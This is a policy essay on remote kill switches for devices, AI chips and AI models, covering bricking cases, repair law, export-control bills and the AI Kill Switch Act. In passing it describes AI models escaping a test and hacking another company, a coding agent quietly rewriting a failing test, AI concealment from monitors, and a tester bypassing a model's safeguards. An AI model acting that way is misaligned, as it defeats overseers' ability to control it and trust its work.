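Companies have reasonable arguments on their side. Piracy costs game makers money, and counterfeits can ruin the reputation of the company whose name they carry. The best argument is safety, and the best example is Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, whose faulty batteries began catching fire in 2016. American regulators announced a formal recall, and customers returned over 90 percent of the phones. Samsung then sent the remaining phones an update that stopped them from charging. Tusikov accepts that this was an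 appropriate use of bricking.

Samsung's case differed from FTDI's because the phones could injure people who had never agreed to any license, a public authority had confirmed the danger, and Samsung had offered owners a remedy before their phones stopped working. FTDI gave no warning that users would see, and some of the chips it disabled might have been in medical or industrial equipment, where a sudden failure could be dangerous.

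Once a lock is in place, a manufacturer can use it for other purposes at little extra cost. Locks that began as protection for films and games spread to printer cartridges. Keurig built coffee machines that rejected other companies' pods. John Deere's license forbids repairs that copy or alter a tractor's software, and farmers may have to haul the tractor to an authorized dealer. These locks protect the manufacturer from competition and have little to do with piracy, but copyright law gave them extra force.

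Tusikov relies on examples and license terms and doesn't count how often companies misuse their control, so the evidence can't show that every lock will spread to new purposes. But the companies in these examples had a commercial reason to extend their locks, and a chip manufacturer would have one too. If Nvidia ran an export lock, it could be tempted to refuse licenses to customers who used a rival's software or bought repairs elsewhere. A regulator with its own key wouldn't have that motive, but it might have others, such as collecting fines.

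### Repair law in 2026

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201's ban on bypassing locks. Repair exemptions covered cars and tractors in 2015, phones and home appliances in 2018, and most consumer devices in 2021. In 2024 the Librarian added commercial kitchen equipment, after complaints about broken ice cream machines. The Librarian refused a broader exemption for industrial and commercial equipment that would have included business servers, so an AI chip in a data center has no general repair exemption. The next round is due in 2027.

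The exemptions let people bypass a lock but don't let anyone sell them a tool for doing it. A farmer may legally unlock a tractor but will have trouble buying a program that does it. The exemption for game consoles is especially narrow. It covers only repairs to the disc drive, so it doesn't apply to the Switch, which has no disc drive.

Tusikov reported in 2019 that 20 American states were considering right-to-repair bills. At least seven states, including California, New York, Minnesota and Texas, have since passed laws covering electronics or farm equipment. Most of these laws require manufacturers to provide parts, manuals and tools on fair terms. Oregon and Colorado also restrict parts pairing, in which a device's software rejects a working part because the manufacturer hasn't registered it to that device. California's law excludes game consoles.

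An EU directive that took effect for manufacturers on July 31, 2026, goes further for the products it covers, which include phones and washing machines but not trains. It bars manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have "legitimate and objective reasons." That exception is open to dispute, because a manufacturer can nearly always cite security.

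Regulators have used older laws too. The US Federal Trade Commission warned Nest that shutting down the Revolv hubs might have caused customers unjustified harm, but took no action. In January 2025 the commission and two states sued Deere over its repair restrictions. Italy's competition authority fined Apple and Samsung in 2018 over updates that slowed older phones. Noto La Diega, a legal scholar, considers it an open question whether Europe's rules against unfair contract terms could help owners whose devices a company disables.

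Most of these protections cover consumers, not the companies that buy AI chips by the thousand. Those companies have better lawyers and more bargaining power than a Kindle owner, and could insist on notice, compensation and a right of appeal in the sales contract. A small company renting a few chips from a cloud provider probably couldn't, and it would lose its work just as quickly if a lock disabled the chips by mistake.

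## Disabling exported equipment across borders

When a company locks a machine in another country, the owner may have no court to turn to, unlike a Kindle owner in Michigan, who could sue Amazon. The company may also be acting for its government or during a war. There are few such cases, and some of the best known may never have happened.

### Harvesters, machine tools and inverters

In spring 2022 Russian soldiers emptied a farm equipment dealership in occupied Melitopol, southern Ukraine. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them about 700 miles to Chechnya. The John Deere combine harvesters would not start on arrival because somebody had locked them remotely. The account is plausible but thinly sourced, since CNN relied on a local businessman who asked not to be named. CNN also did not make clear whether the dealer or Deere had sent the command.

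The people holding the harvesters were reportedly looking for Russian specialists to bypass the lock, and could sell the machines for parts if that failed. As with a locked iPhone, the lock reduced the thieves' profit but didn't return the property. The writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that Deere has the same power over farmers everywhere, and that anyone who broke into its systems might have it too.

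Some machine tools lock without any command from outside. The manufacturer DMG Mori fits its computer-controlled lathes and milling machines with a sensor that detects when they are moved. A moved machine won't run again until the manufacturer confirms the new site and unlocks it. Export officials care about this because the same machine can make parts for pumps or missiles.

This lock is probably the closest existing parallel to a chip lock for export control. The manufacturer installs it before the sale, it doesn't need a network, and an honest owner rarely triggers it because a machine weighing several tons seldom moves. Technicians move servers much more often, so the same sensor on an AI chip would cause many more false alarms. The lock also can't detect misuse. A factory could buy a machine to make pumps and use it to make missile parts, and the lock wouldn't trigger unless someone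 moved the machine.

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that houses use. An on-screen message instructed owners not to use the inverter in the United States and to contact their supplier. Sol-Ark was Deye's exclusive American distributor, but these inverters had reached the country through other sellers. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorization check. When Reuters revisited the case in May 2025, it could not determine how many inverters had stopped working.

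The motive appears to have been commercial. Like FTDI's customers, the owners had paid for working equipment, and many had probably never heard of the distribution agreement. People who worry about the power grid were less concerned with the motive than with the ability of a company in China to switch off electrical equipment in America. The same month, Lithuania's parliament voted to bar Chinese companies from remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

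### Starlink's terminals in Ukraine

SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, can disable a terminal by denying it service. The terminal is useless without the satellites, so SpaceX doesn't need to build a lock into it.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to turn on Starlink coverage around Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had also told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

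By early 2026 Russian forces were using Starlink too, with terminals they had obtained through other countries and sometimes mounted on attack drones. In February Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a whitelist, under which SpaceX would serve only those terminals in Ukraine that their owners had registered and the Ukrainian government had approved. Musk said the steps against unauthorized Russian use seemed to have worked, and Ukrainian officials said Russian units had lost communications along much of the front.

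The whitelist worked because SpaceX no longer had to determine which terminals were Russian, which had been difficult because both armies used the same equipment a few kilometers apart. Any unregistered terminal would stop working. But some Ukrainians, including soldiers, also lost their connections because they hadn't registered in time. Ukrainian officials also warned that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals on their behalf.

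Expiring licenses would work in a similar way for AI chips, since a chip would stop working unless somebody approved its continued use. But SpaceX has an advantage over a chip regulator because a Starlink terminal can't work without its satellites. A chip can run offline, so the regulator would have to rely on a lock in the chip itself, which a smuggler could take their time attacking.

### Switches that may not exist

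In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML could remotely disable machines it had sold to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had told Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down. ASML has not needed to use the switch.

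It isn't clear how much difference the switch would make. The machines need frequent maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so they would soon stop being useful if ASML's engineers stayed away. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many US allies fly. Fear of one spread in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. A spokesperson for the German defense company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the switch was "more than just a rumor". The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch.

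The allies' underlying worry is reasonable, though. An F-35 needs American spare parts, software and data about enemy radars, and a fleet without them would gradually become less useful. An AI chip such as the H100, by contrast, can keep computing for years without help from Nvidia. A lock would give Washington a degree of control over chips that it already has over fighter jets.

| Case | Status |
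|---|---|
| Machine tools that lock when moved | Confirmed feature |
| Deye's inverters, 2024 | Confirmed act |
| Starlink's whitelist, 2026 | Confirmed act |
| Starlink's coverage cut, September 2022 | Reported act, which SpaceX disputes |
| The harvesters from Melitopol, 2022 | Reported act, from one unnamed source |
| ASML's machines in Taiwan | Reported capability, never used |
| The F-35 | Fear, which the Pentagon calls unfounded |

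### China's accusation against Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025, then said in mid-July that it would allow sales again. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks.

The regulator cited American lawmakers who had called for tracking features in advanced chips, and American AI experts who had claimed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and published its blog post against kill switches a few days later.

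Nvidia's denial is hard to check because outsiders can't examine every circuit in a chip, and Nvidia controls the signing key for the firmware. But the Chinese regulator's accusation was also weak, because it relied only on what Americans had proposed to build. At that point, no law required a tracking feature, let alone a kill switch.

China then went further. In August an account linked to state television called the H20 unsafe, and Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those in early construction had to remove any foreign ones.

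China also had reasons to ban Nvidia's products that were unrelated to a kill switch. It has been trying for years to build up its own chipmakers, and a ban guarantees them customers. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders took this as an insult.

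In January 2026, according to Reuters, China approved a first batch of several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s, which are much more powerful than the H20. Officials who were sure that Nvidia could switch off its chips would be unlikely to approve so many. They might if they thought the risk was tolerable for a private company but not for the state, which would also explain the stricter rule for state-funded data centers. Either way, suspicion of a kill switch seems to have been one reason for China's measures, but probably not the main one.

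### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The Center for Data Innovation argued in 2024 that customers who think the US government can turn off their computers have a reason to buy from another supplier. The strength of that reason depends on how likely they think a shutdown is and how good the alternative is.

In an invented example, a data center with American chips would earn $30 million a year for four years, or $120 million in total. A rival's slower chips would earn $24 million a year, or $96 million. If the buyer expects a 5 percent chance at the start of each year that somebody will permanently disable the American chips, the expected earnings from those chips fall to about $106 million, which is still more than the rival's chips would earn. At 10 percent, they fall to about $93 million, and the rival's chips become the better choice. The buyer would switch at a little under 9 percent.

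Few companies in countries friendly to the United States would put the risk that high. But the example treats a shutdown as an ordinary business risk, like a fire. A government would worry that Washington might use the switch in a crisis, when it needed its computers most, and might accept much slower chips to avoid that. If the rival's chips improved and earned $28 million a year, a yearly shutdown risk of about 3 percent would be enough to make even the commercial buyer choose them. Nvidia would therefore lose more sales because of a switch as its lead shrank.

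Sales of the F-35 suggest that suspicion of a kill switch matters less to buyers when the alternatives are poor. Spain dropped its plans to buy the jet in August 2025, though it also wanted to spend its defense budget in Europe. Denmark announced in October that it would buy 16 more, even though President Trump had been demanding that it give up Greenland.

Demand in China supports the same conclusion. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into the country in 2024. The buyers accepted chips that had no warranty and came from a company under constant political attack. Those chips had no lock, however, so we can't infer from these sales what buyers would pay for chips that Washington could turn off.

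Supporters of location checks reply that without them, buyers may get no American chips at all, because officials who can't track chips may refuse to allow exports to whole countries. The Action Fund argues that such refusals push those countries toward Chinese suppliers and make the United States look unreliable.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in November 2026, requires a license for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An honest Malaysian company therefore faces a license requirement that an American company in the same city can avoid. Proof of where the chips are could be a fairer test.

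This reply supports location checks better than it supports a switch. Suppose 20 companies in one country each want 5,000 chips, and two of them are fronts for smugglers. If officials refuse all 20, they keep 10,000 chips from smugglers but block 90,000 honest sales. If they instead approve 1,000 chips per company at a time and check the location of each batch before approving the next, the two smugglers get 2,000 chips in total and the honest companies get all of theirs. A switch would then be useful only for those 2,000 chips, but all 18 honest companies would have to accept it too.

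The case for a kill switch is stronger when the first shipment is large. Without one, a smuggler who received all 5,000 chips at once would lose only future orders when a check exposed the fraud. Officials could instead keep first shipments small, which would annoy customers but wouldn't require new hardware.

Supporters also can't guarantee that verification would lead to more sales. The drafts of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send Congress any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with the new safeguards, but the Secretary could make none, and nobody would have to adopt any. A foreign buyer might accept tracking and still face the same restrictions.

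### How the Chip Security Act lost its switch

Representative Bill Foster originally planned to have chips locked if they lacked the proper export license. In early May 2025, he told Reuters that a forthcoming bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing unlicensed chips from booting up. Reuters noted that preventing them from booting would be technically harder than tracking them.

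The *Chip Security Act*, which U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced later that month with Foster among its supporters, was milder. It would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Exporters would have had to report promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

The lock remained only as a subject for study. Within a year, the Secretary would have had to assess further mechanisms, including methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this phrase to mean slowing the chips down or installing a kill switch.

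The critics had some reason to worry, because the study could have led to a requirement. If the Secretary judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, the bill would have obliged the Secretary to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the assessment. The Secretary could therefore have ordered chipmakers to install a kill switch without another vote in Congress.

By March 2026 the bill had changed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed it, told lawmakers that the new version included a rule to keep the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26 by 42 votes to 0, according to American Compass, another supporter.

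Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, contains his text. It includes the clause the Action Fund quotes, under which nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Some of the Polish trains allegedly had a similar restriction and stopped working near independent workshops.

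| | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A reliable way to detect diversion, within one year |
| How companies can comply | Location verification | Options include location checks, audits and attestations by trusted companies |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Secretary must study it | No longer on the list of subjects to study |
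| Further mechanisms | Secretary must require those judged appropriate | Secretary may require those judged appropriate |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | No direction to require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules would harm American competitiveness and other conditions are met |

The waiver is a concession to the argument about lost sales. The Secretary could suspend any of the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, conflicted with national security, and left the market with too many foreign chips that the rules didn't cover. The Secretary would first have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and wait at least 30 days.

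### What the clause does and doesn't rule out

The bill's June text does not ban building a kill switch. The clause only rules out reading the bill as an instruction to the Secretary to require one, so Nvidia could still add a switch voluntarily. Supporters have made the clause sound stronger than it is. The Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

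The word "direct" may also leave a gap. A lawyer could argue that a law that doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch might still allow the Secretary to require one, since the Secretary may add further mechanisms later. This reading seems strained, because the clause was plainly meant to reassure people who feared such a requirement. Another line preserves all the Secretary's existing powers under export law, so the Commerce Department might also try to make a lock a condition of individual export licenses. Its legal authority to do so would depend on those older laws.

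Foreign buyers may care as much about tracking as about remote disabling. The Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and officials would get no live feed. Under the June text, however, the Secretary could verify where exported chips are, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Tracking cannot disable a chip, but it would give the American government a list of foreign data centers that some allies might not want it to have.

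Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date can prepare for the inspectors. The dummy servers in the New York case illustrate this risk. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the president had signed the June text in December 2026, companies might not have had to comply until December 2027. By the estimate Petrie cites, the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, so more than half of the world's Nvidia computing power by then would have been sold during the wait.

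The stronger mechanisms would take even longer, possibly until the end of 2030, because the Secretary would have two years to finish the first assessment of possible improvements and another two to require them. The text also could not be read to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. Requiring a design like Petrie's security blocks would therefore take a different law, even if somebody found a way around the clause on kill switches.

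### The defense bill of December 2026

Huizenga's text doesn't seem to have come up for debate in the House that summer. His entry in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the defense bill, is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report that senior senators had put the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the defense bill, along with two other bills restricting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

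On December 8, a senior House Republican released the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that some of the language comes from the Chip Security Act.

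Neither report mentions the clause on kill switches, so it is unclear whether the negotiators kept it. The reports also don't describe any requirement to disable chips. If the negotiators dropped the clause, the bill wouldn't by itself create a kill switch, but a future Secretary who wanted one would face one less obstacle.

The bill was not yet law when Shepardson and Freifeld wrote about it. They reported that the House could vote on it that week, and that it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

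The rest of the bill could make smuggling more profitable. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips legally would presumably pay more for smuggled ones. The tracking requirements could help American officials find out where the chips went but would still give them no way to turn the chips off.

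## Who may give the order, and with what safeguards

In 2008 Microsoft was seeking a patent on "Digital Manners Policies", which would silence phones in cinemas and turn off phone cameras in changing rooms. The security expert Bruce Schneier responded in a Wired column, *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, by asking who would get authority over other people's devices, how they would get it, what would keep them from abusing it, and whether an owner could override them. A burglar might use the same signal to turn off a security camera, or a police officer might use it to stop people from filming.

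In his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called a device "tethered" if its maker can still change it after the sale. He warned that a government that can give orders to the maker can enforce a rule on every tethered device at once, which he called perfect enforcement. Ordinary enforcement is slow and costly, so officials have to decide which violations matter. The slowness also gives people time to challenge a bad rule before it reaches everyone, and they lose that time under perfect enforcement.

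Officials who chase chip smugglers can't enforce the rules they already have. A remote lock could help them, but if a rule were badly written, the lock would also impose it on every honest owner on the same day.

In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, writes that when a company remotely disables a device and somebody gets hurt, the victim often recovers nothing, because the contract disclaimed liability or warned that the company might interfere. She would expand companies' liability to give them a reason to consider the harm before acting. That would be a good check on a chip manufacturer, but a weaker one on the US government, which people can generally sue only where Congress has allowed it.

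### Five possible holders of the switch

The owner is the safest choice to give the order when the owner wants the chips to stop. After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI can stop first and investigate later because it bears the consequences of a mistaken pause and can restart its own agents. But an owner who has smuggled the chips won't switch them off.

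A manufacturer knows its hardware and already signs the firmware, but it might use a lock against its competitors, as some companies with digital locks did. A government can act quickly and, at least in a democracy, answers to voters and courts. But it can also use the lock to punish a company it dislikes or pressure another country.

A court is better placed to hear both sides. It can't detect a breach or sign an order itself, so it would have to authorize someone who could. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but someone has to bring a case first. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI company refused to stop a dangerous system, the realistic way to shut it down would be through the courts.

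| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger | Could stop a smuggled chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bears the cost of a mistake | Won't act against itself | No |
| Manufacturer | Knows the hardware | Commercial motives | Yes |
| One government | Speed, and some public accountability | Political motives | Yes |
| Court | Can hear both sides | Delay | Only through whoever holds the key |
| Several governments | None can act alone | Deadlock | Yes, if enough of them agree |

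The roles can also be divided. In one version of the 2024 chip-license idea, which Slashdot summarized, a regulator would renew the licenses and the chip's producer would administer them. The regulator then couldn't stop chips without somebody at the company noticing, and the company would have no authority of its own to refuse a license. This division is sensible, but it doesn't help much if the regulator can order the company to keep quiet.

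### When a supplier switched off Revlon's warehouses

Companies have been disabling each other's computers over unpaid bills for decades. In 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon withheld a payment to Logisticon, a small California company, because it was unhappy with the warehouse software it had bought. One night that October, Logisticon dialed into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Two of Revlon's distribution centers stopped for about three days, which Revlon said held up some $20 million of deliveries. Logisticon called this repossession and Revlon called it extortion, but they settled out of court, so no judge decided who was right.

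The next year, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.*, a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had remotely deactivated software, as its contract allowed, after its customers stopped paying. The commercial code that American states share gives lenders a similar right. After a default, they may disable equipment used as collateral without going to court first, as long as they don't breach the peace. That rule supports some of the lenders' locks on cars.

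Lawyers call it "electronic self-help" when a creditor disables a product remotely without asking a court. In 1999 the commission that drafts model laws for American states proposed general rules for it in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Under the act, a software supplier could disable a program only if the customer had separately agreed to that remedy. The supplier had to give 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name someone the customer could contact. It could not disable the program if it had reason to know that doing so would endanger public safety or seriously harm third parties. A customer could claim damages for a wrongful shutdown, whatever the contract said.

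These limits didn't satisfy the critics, and in 2002 the commission amended the model law to ban electronic self-help. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act, both in earlier versions, so most of the country never got a single clear rule.

These rules assume that the customer has agreed to terms and failed to pay. The owner of an AI chip may have paid in full, and a government that locks the chip is not a creditor. The government would need a statute, and in the United States it would also have to provide constitutional due process, which usually means a hearing before officials take someone's property. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down state laws that let sellers have goods seized without such a hearing from customers who were behind on payments.

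In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city destroy 47 barrels of poultry that it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if the poultry had been good. An AI system that had escaped and was attacking hospitals would probably count as an emergency, but a failed location check probably wouldn't, since waiting a few weeks for a hearing does little harm. An earlier hearing would give honest owners a chance to object, even though a smuggler might not attend.

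### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the American government shut down Anthropic's two newest AI models without a procedure designed for that purpose. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. It was probably an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

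The legal basis for the order was not public when Rozenshtein wrote, and it was open to doubt. American export law clearly covers giving a foreigner a copy of a controlled technology, but it is much less clear that it covers letting a foreigner use a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented.

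The two sides also disagreed about the facts, and nobody had to settle that dispute before the models went offline. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards on one of the models in a way that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

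*License to model* (2026), by the international law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the government let a limited set of vetted users back onto one of the models on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had chosen to cooperate and never challenged the order in court. A challenge would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. No court has therefore tested the government's reading of its powers, and a future official could rely on it again.

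Rozenshtein thinks that if the federal government is to switch models on and off, Congress should set "meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the House bill that followed in July, would supply such a process. Congressman Ted Lieu's office complained in its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill applies to companies that offer AI models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers only models whose training would cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.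 These companies would have to be able to suspend particular users, cut off everyone or shut the model down, but the bill doesn't require anyone to put a lock in a chip.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment by the AI system from those monitoring it, or a loss of control. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

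The definition of a loss of control is very broad and includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that quietly rewrote a failing test to make it pass would arguably qualify. The main protection against overreaction is therefore the next requirement, that the action be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. For the coding agent, that might mean suspending one account.

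Suppose the Secretary orders a company to shut down a model at noon on a Monday. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell users as far as it can. It has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the model stays off in the meantime. If it asks at the last moment, the Secretary has until noon on the following Monday to answer. Under the bill, no answer by the deadline counts as a refusal.

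Treating silence as a refusal at least spares the company an indefinite wait for a reply. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, and the bill doesn't appear to require it to ask the Secretary first. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no limit on how long the order can last. If the Secretary never gave reasons for refusing, the judges would have less to review.

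A company that defied the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns an average of about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum fine is nearly 15 times that. But the Secretary could impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that was certain the order was illegal could keep its model running and argue its case, but it would risk being fined.

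The sponsors say the bill addresses both the June shutdown and OpenAI's escaped models, but it may not fit either well. In June a tester found that people could get around a model's safeguards. Nobody had died, and the model had not obviously pursued a goal of its own, so it's hard to see which kind of covered incident this was. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, and the company's lawyers could point to the exemption for structured testing. The better reading is that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a controlled test, but Congress could make that explicit.

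### Objections to the bill

Klaassen and Frazier, also writing for Lawfare, complain that it is still unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch and when that would be justified. The bill does say who decides, but it is much vaguer about when, because the incidents it covers range from a cheating coding agent to ten deaths.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), also in Lawfare, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. This is a fair warning about laws drafted days after an alarming incident, but it doesn't show that this fix is wrong. A company that sells a powerful model should be able to turn it off whether or not the model has "gone rogue".

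*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. Hospitals or power companies that depended on a model could suffer if it were shut down. The bill partly addresses this, because the Secretary must consider the risk to infrastructure when writing the rules and may require companies to move users to a backup or an older model. The comparison with Clipper is less convincing, because Clipper was special hardware with government-held keys, which is much closer to a chip lock than to this bill.

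### California and Britain

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked experts to consider an AI shutoff alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It didn't require a kill switch, though Newsom's office advertised it as a step toward one.

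The recommendations, released on November 18, would require companies to have a verified way to contain and shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could use this power when a company refused to act (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). The federal bill lacks this useful limit, since the Secretary could send an order without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

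The California recommendations would also have companies report critical incidents within 48 hours, while the federal bill allows 15 days. An emergency power is of little use if officials learn about the emergency two weeks later. The recommendations aren't legally binding, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

In Britain, by contrast, the government refused on September 11 to create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Members of the House of Lords had asked for these powers, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere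 or if somebody abroad built another, according to BBC reporting relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

The British argument is strong for a model attacking from abroad but weaker for one running in a British data center, which the government could stop. In October the government instead proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would let officials inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. So Britain wants information about foreign models even though it doesn't expect to be able to turn them off.

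### What a lock in the chip would add

Under the AI Kill Switch Act or California's plan, someone at the company has to carry out the order, and that person can call a lawyer, tell the officials they have the wrong model, or refuse. A chip lock works without anyone's cooperation, so the chip stops when the order arrives or the license lapses, and any hearing comes afterwards.

A remote lock works without the owner's cooperation, which makes it useful against a smuggler in China who would never obey an American order. It also means that an owner in California loses the chance to argue before the shutdown. This is close to what Zittrain meant by perfect enforcement. Because the lock would be cheap to use, officials might use it in cases where they would never have sent inspectors.

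A chip lock is also less precise than having a company suspend one user of a model. In a rented data center, a lock may stop the work of dozens of customers uninvolved in the dispute. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will stop an incident, and to work out who controls it and how to check that it worked.

Expiring licenses raise a further problem, because a chip can stop working without any government decision. Under American administrative law, if the holder of a federal license applies for renewal on time, the old license generally stays in force until the agency decides. A chip with an expired license, however, stops working even if a renewal application is pending. Congress has exempted export licensing from the general rule, so a law on chip licenses would need to include its own version. For example, automatic renewals could continue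 until an official signed a refusal that gave reasons.

### Three keys out of five

Threshold approval is meant to avoid relying on one trusted key holder. In the simplest version, each chip stores five public keys and carries out an order only if at least three of the five key holders have validly signed it.

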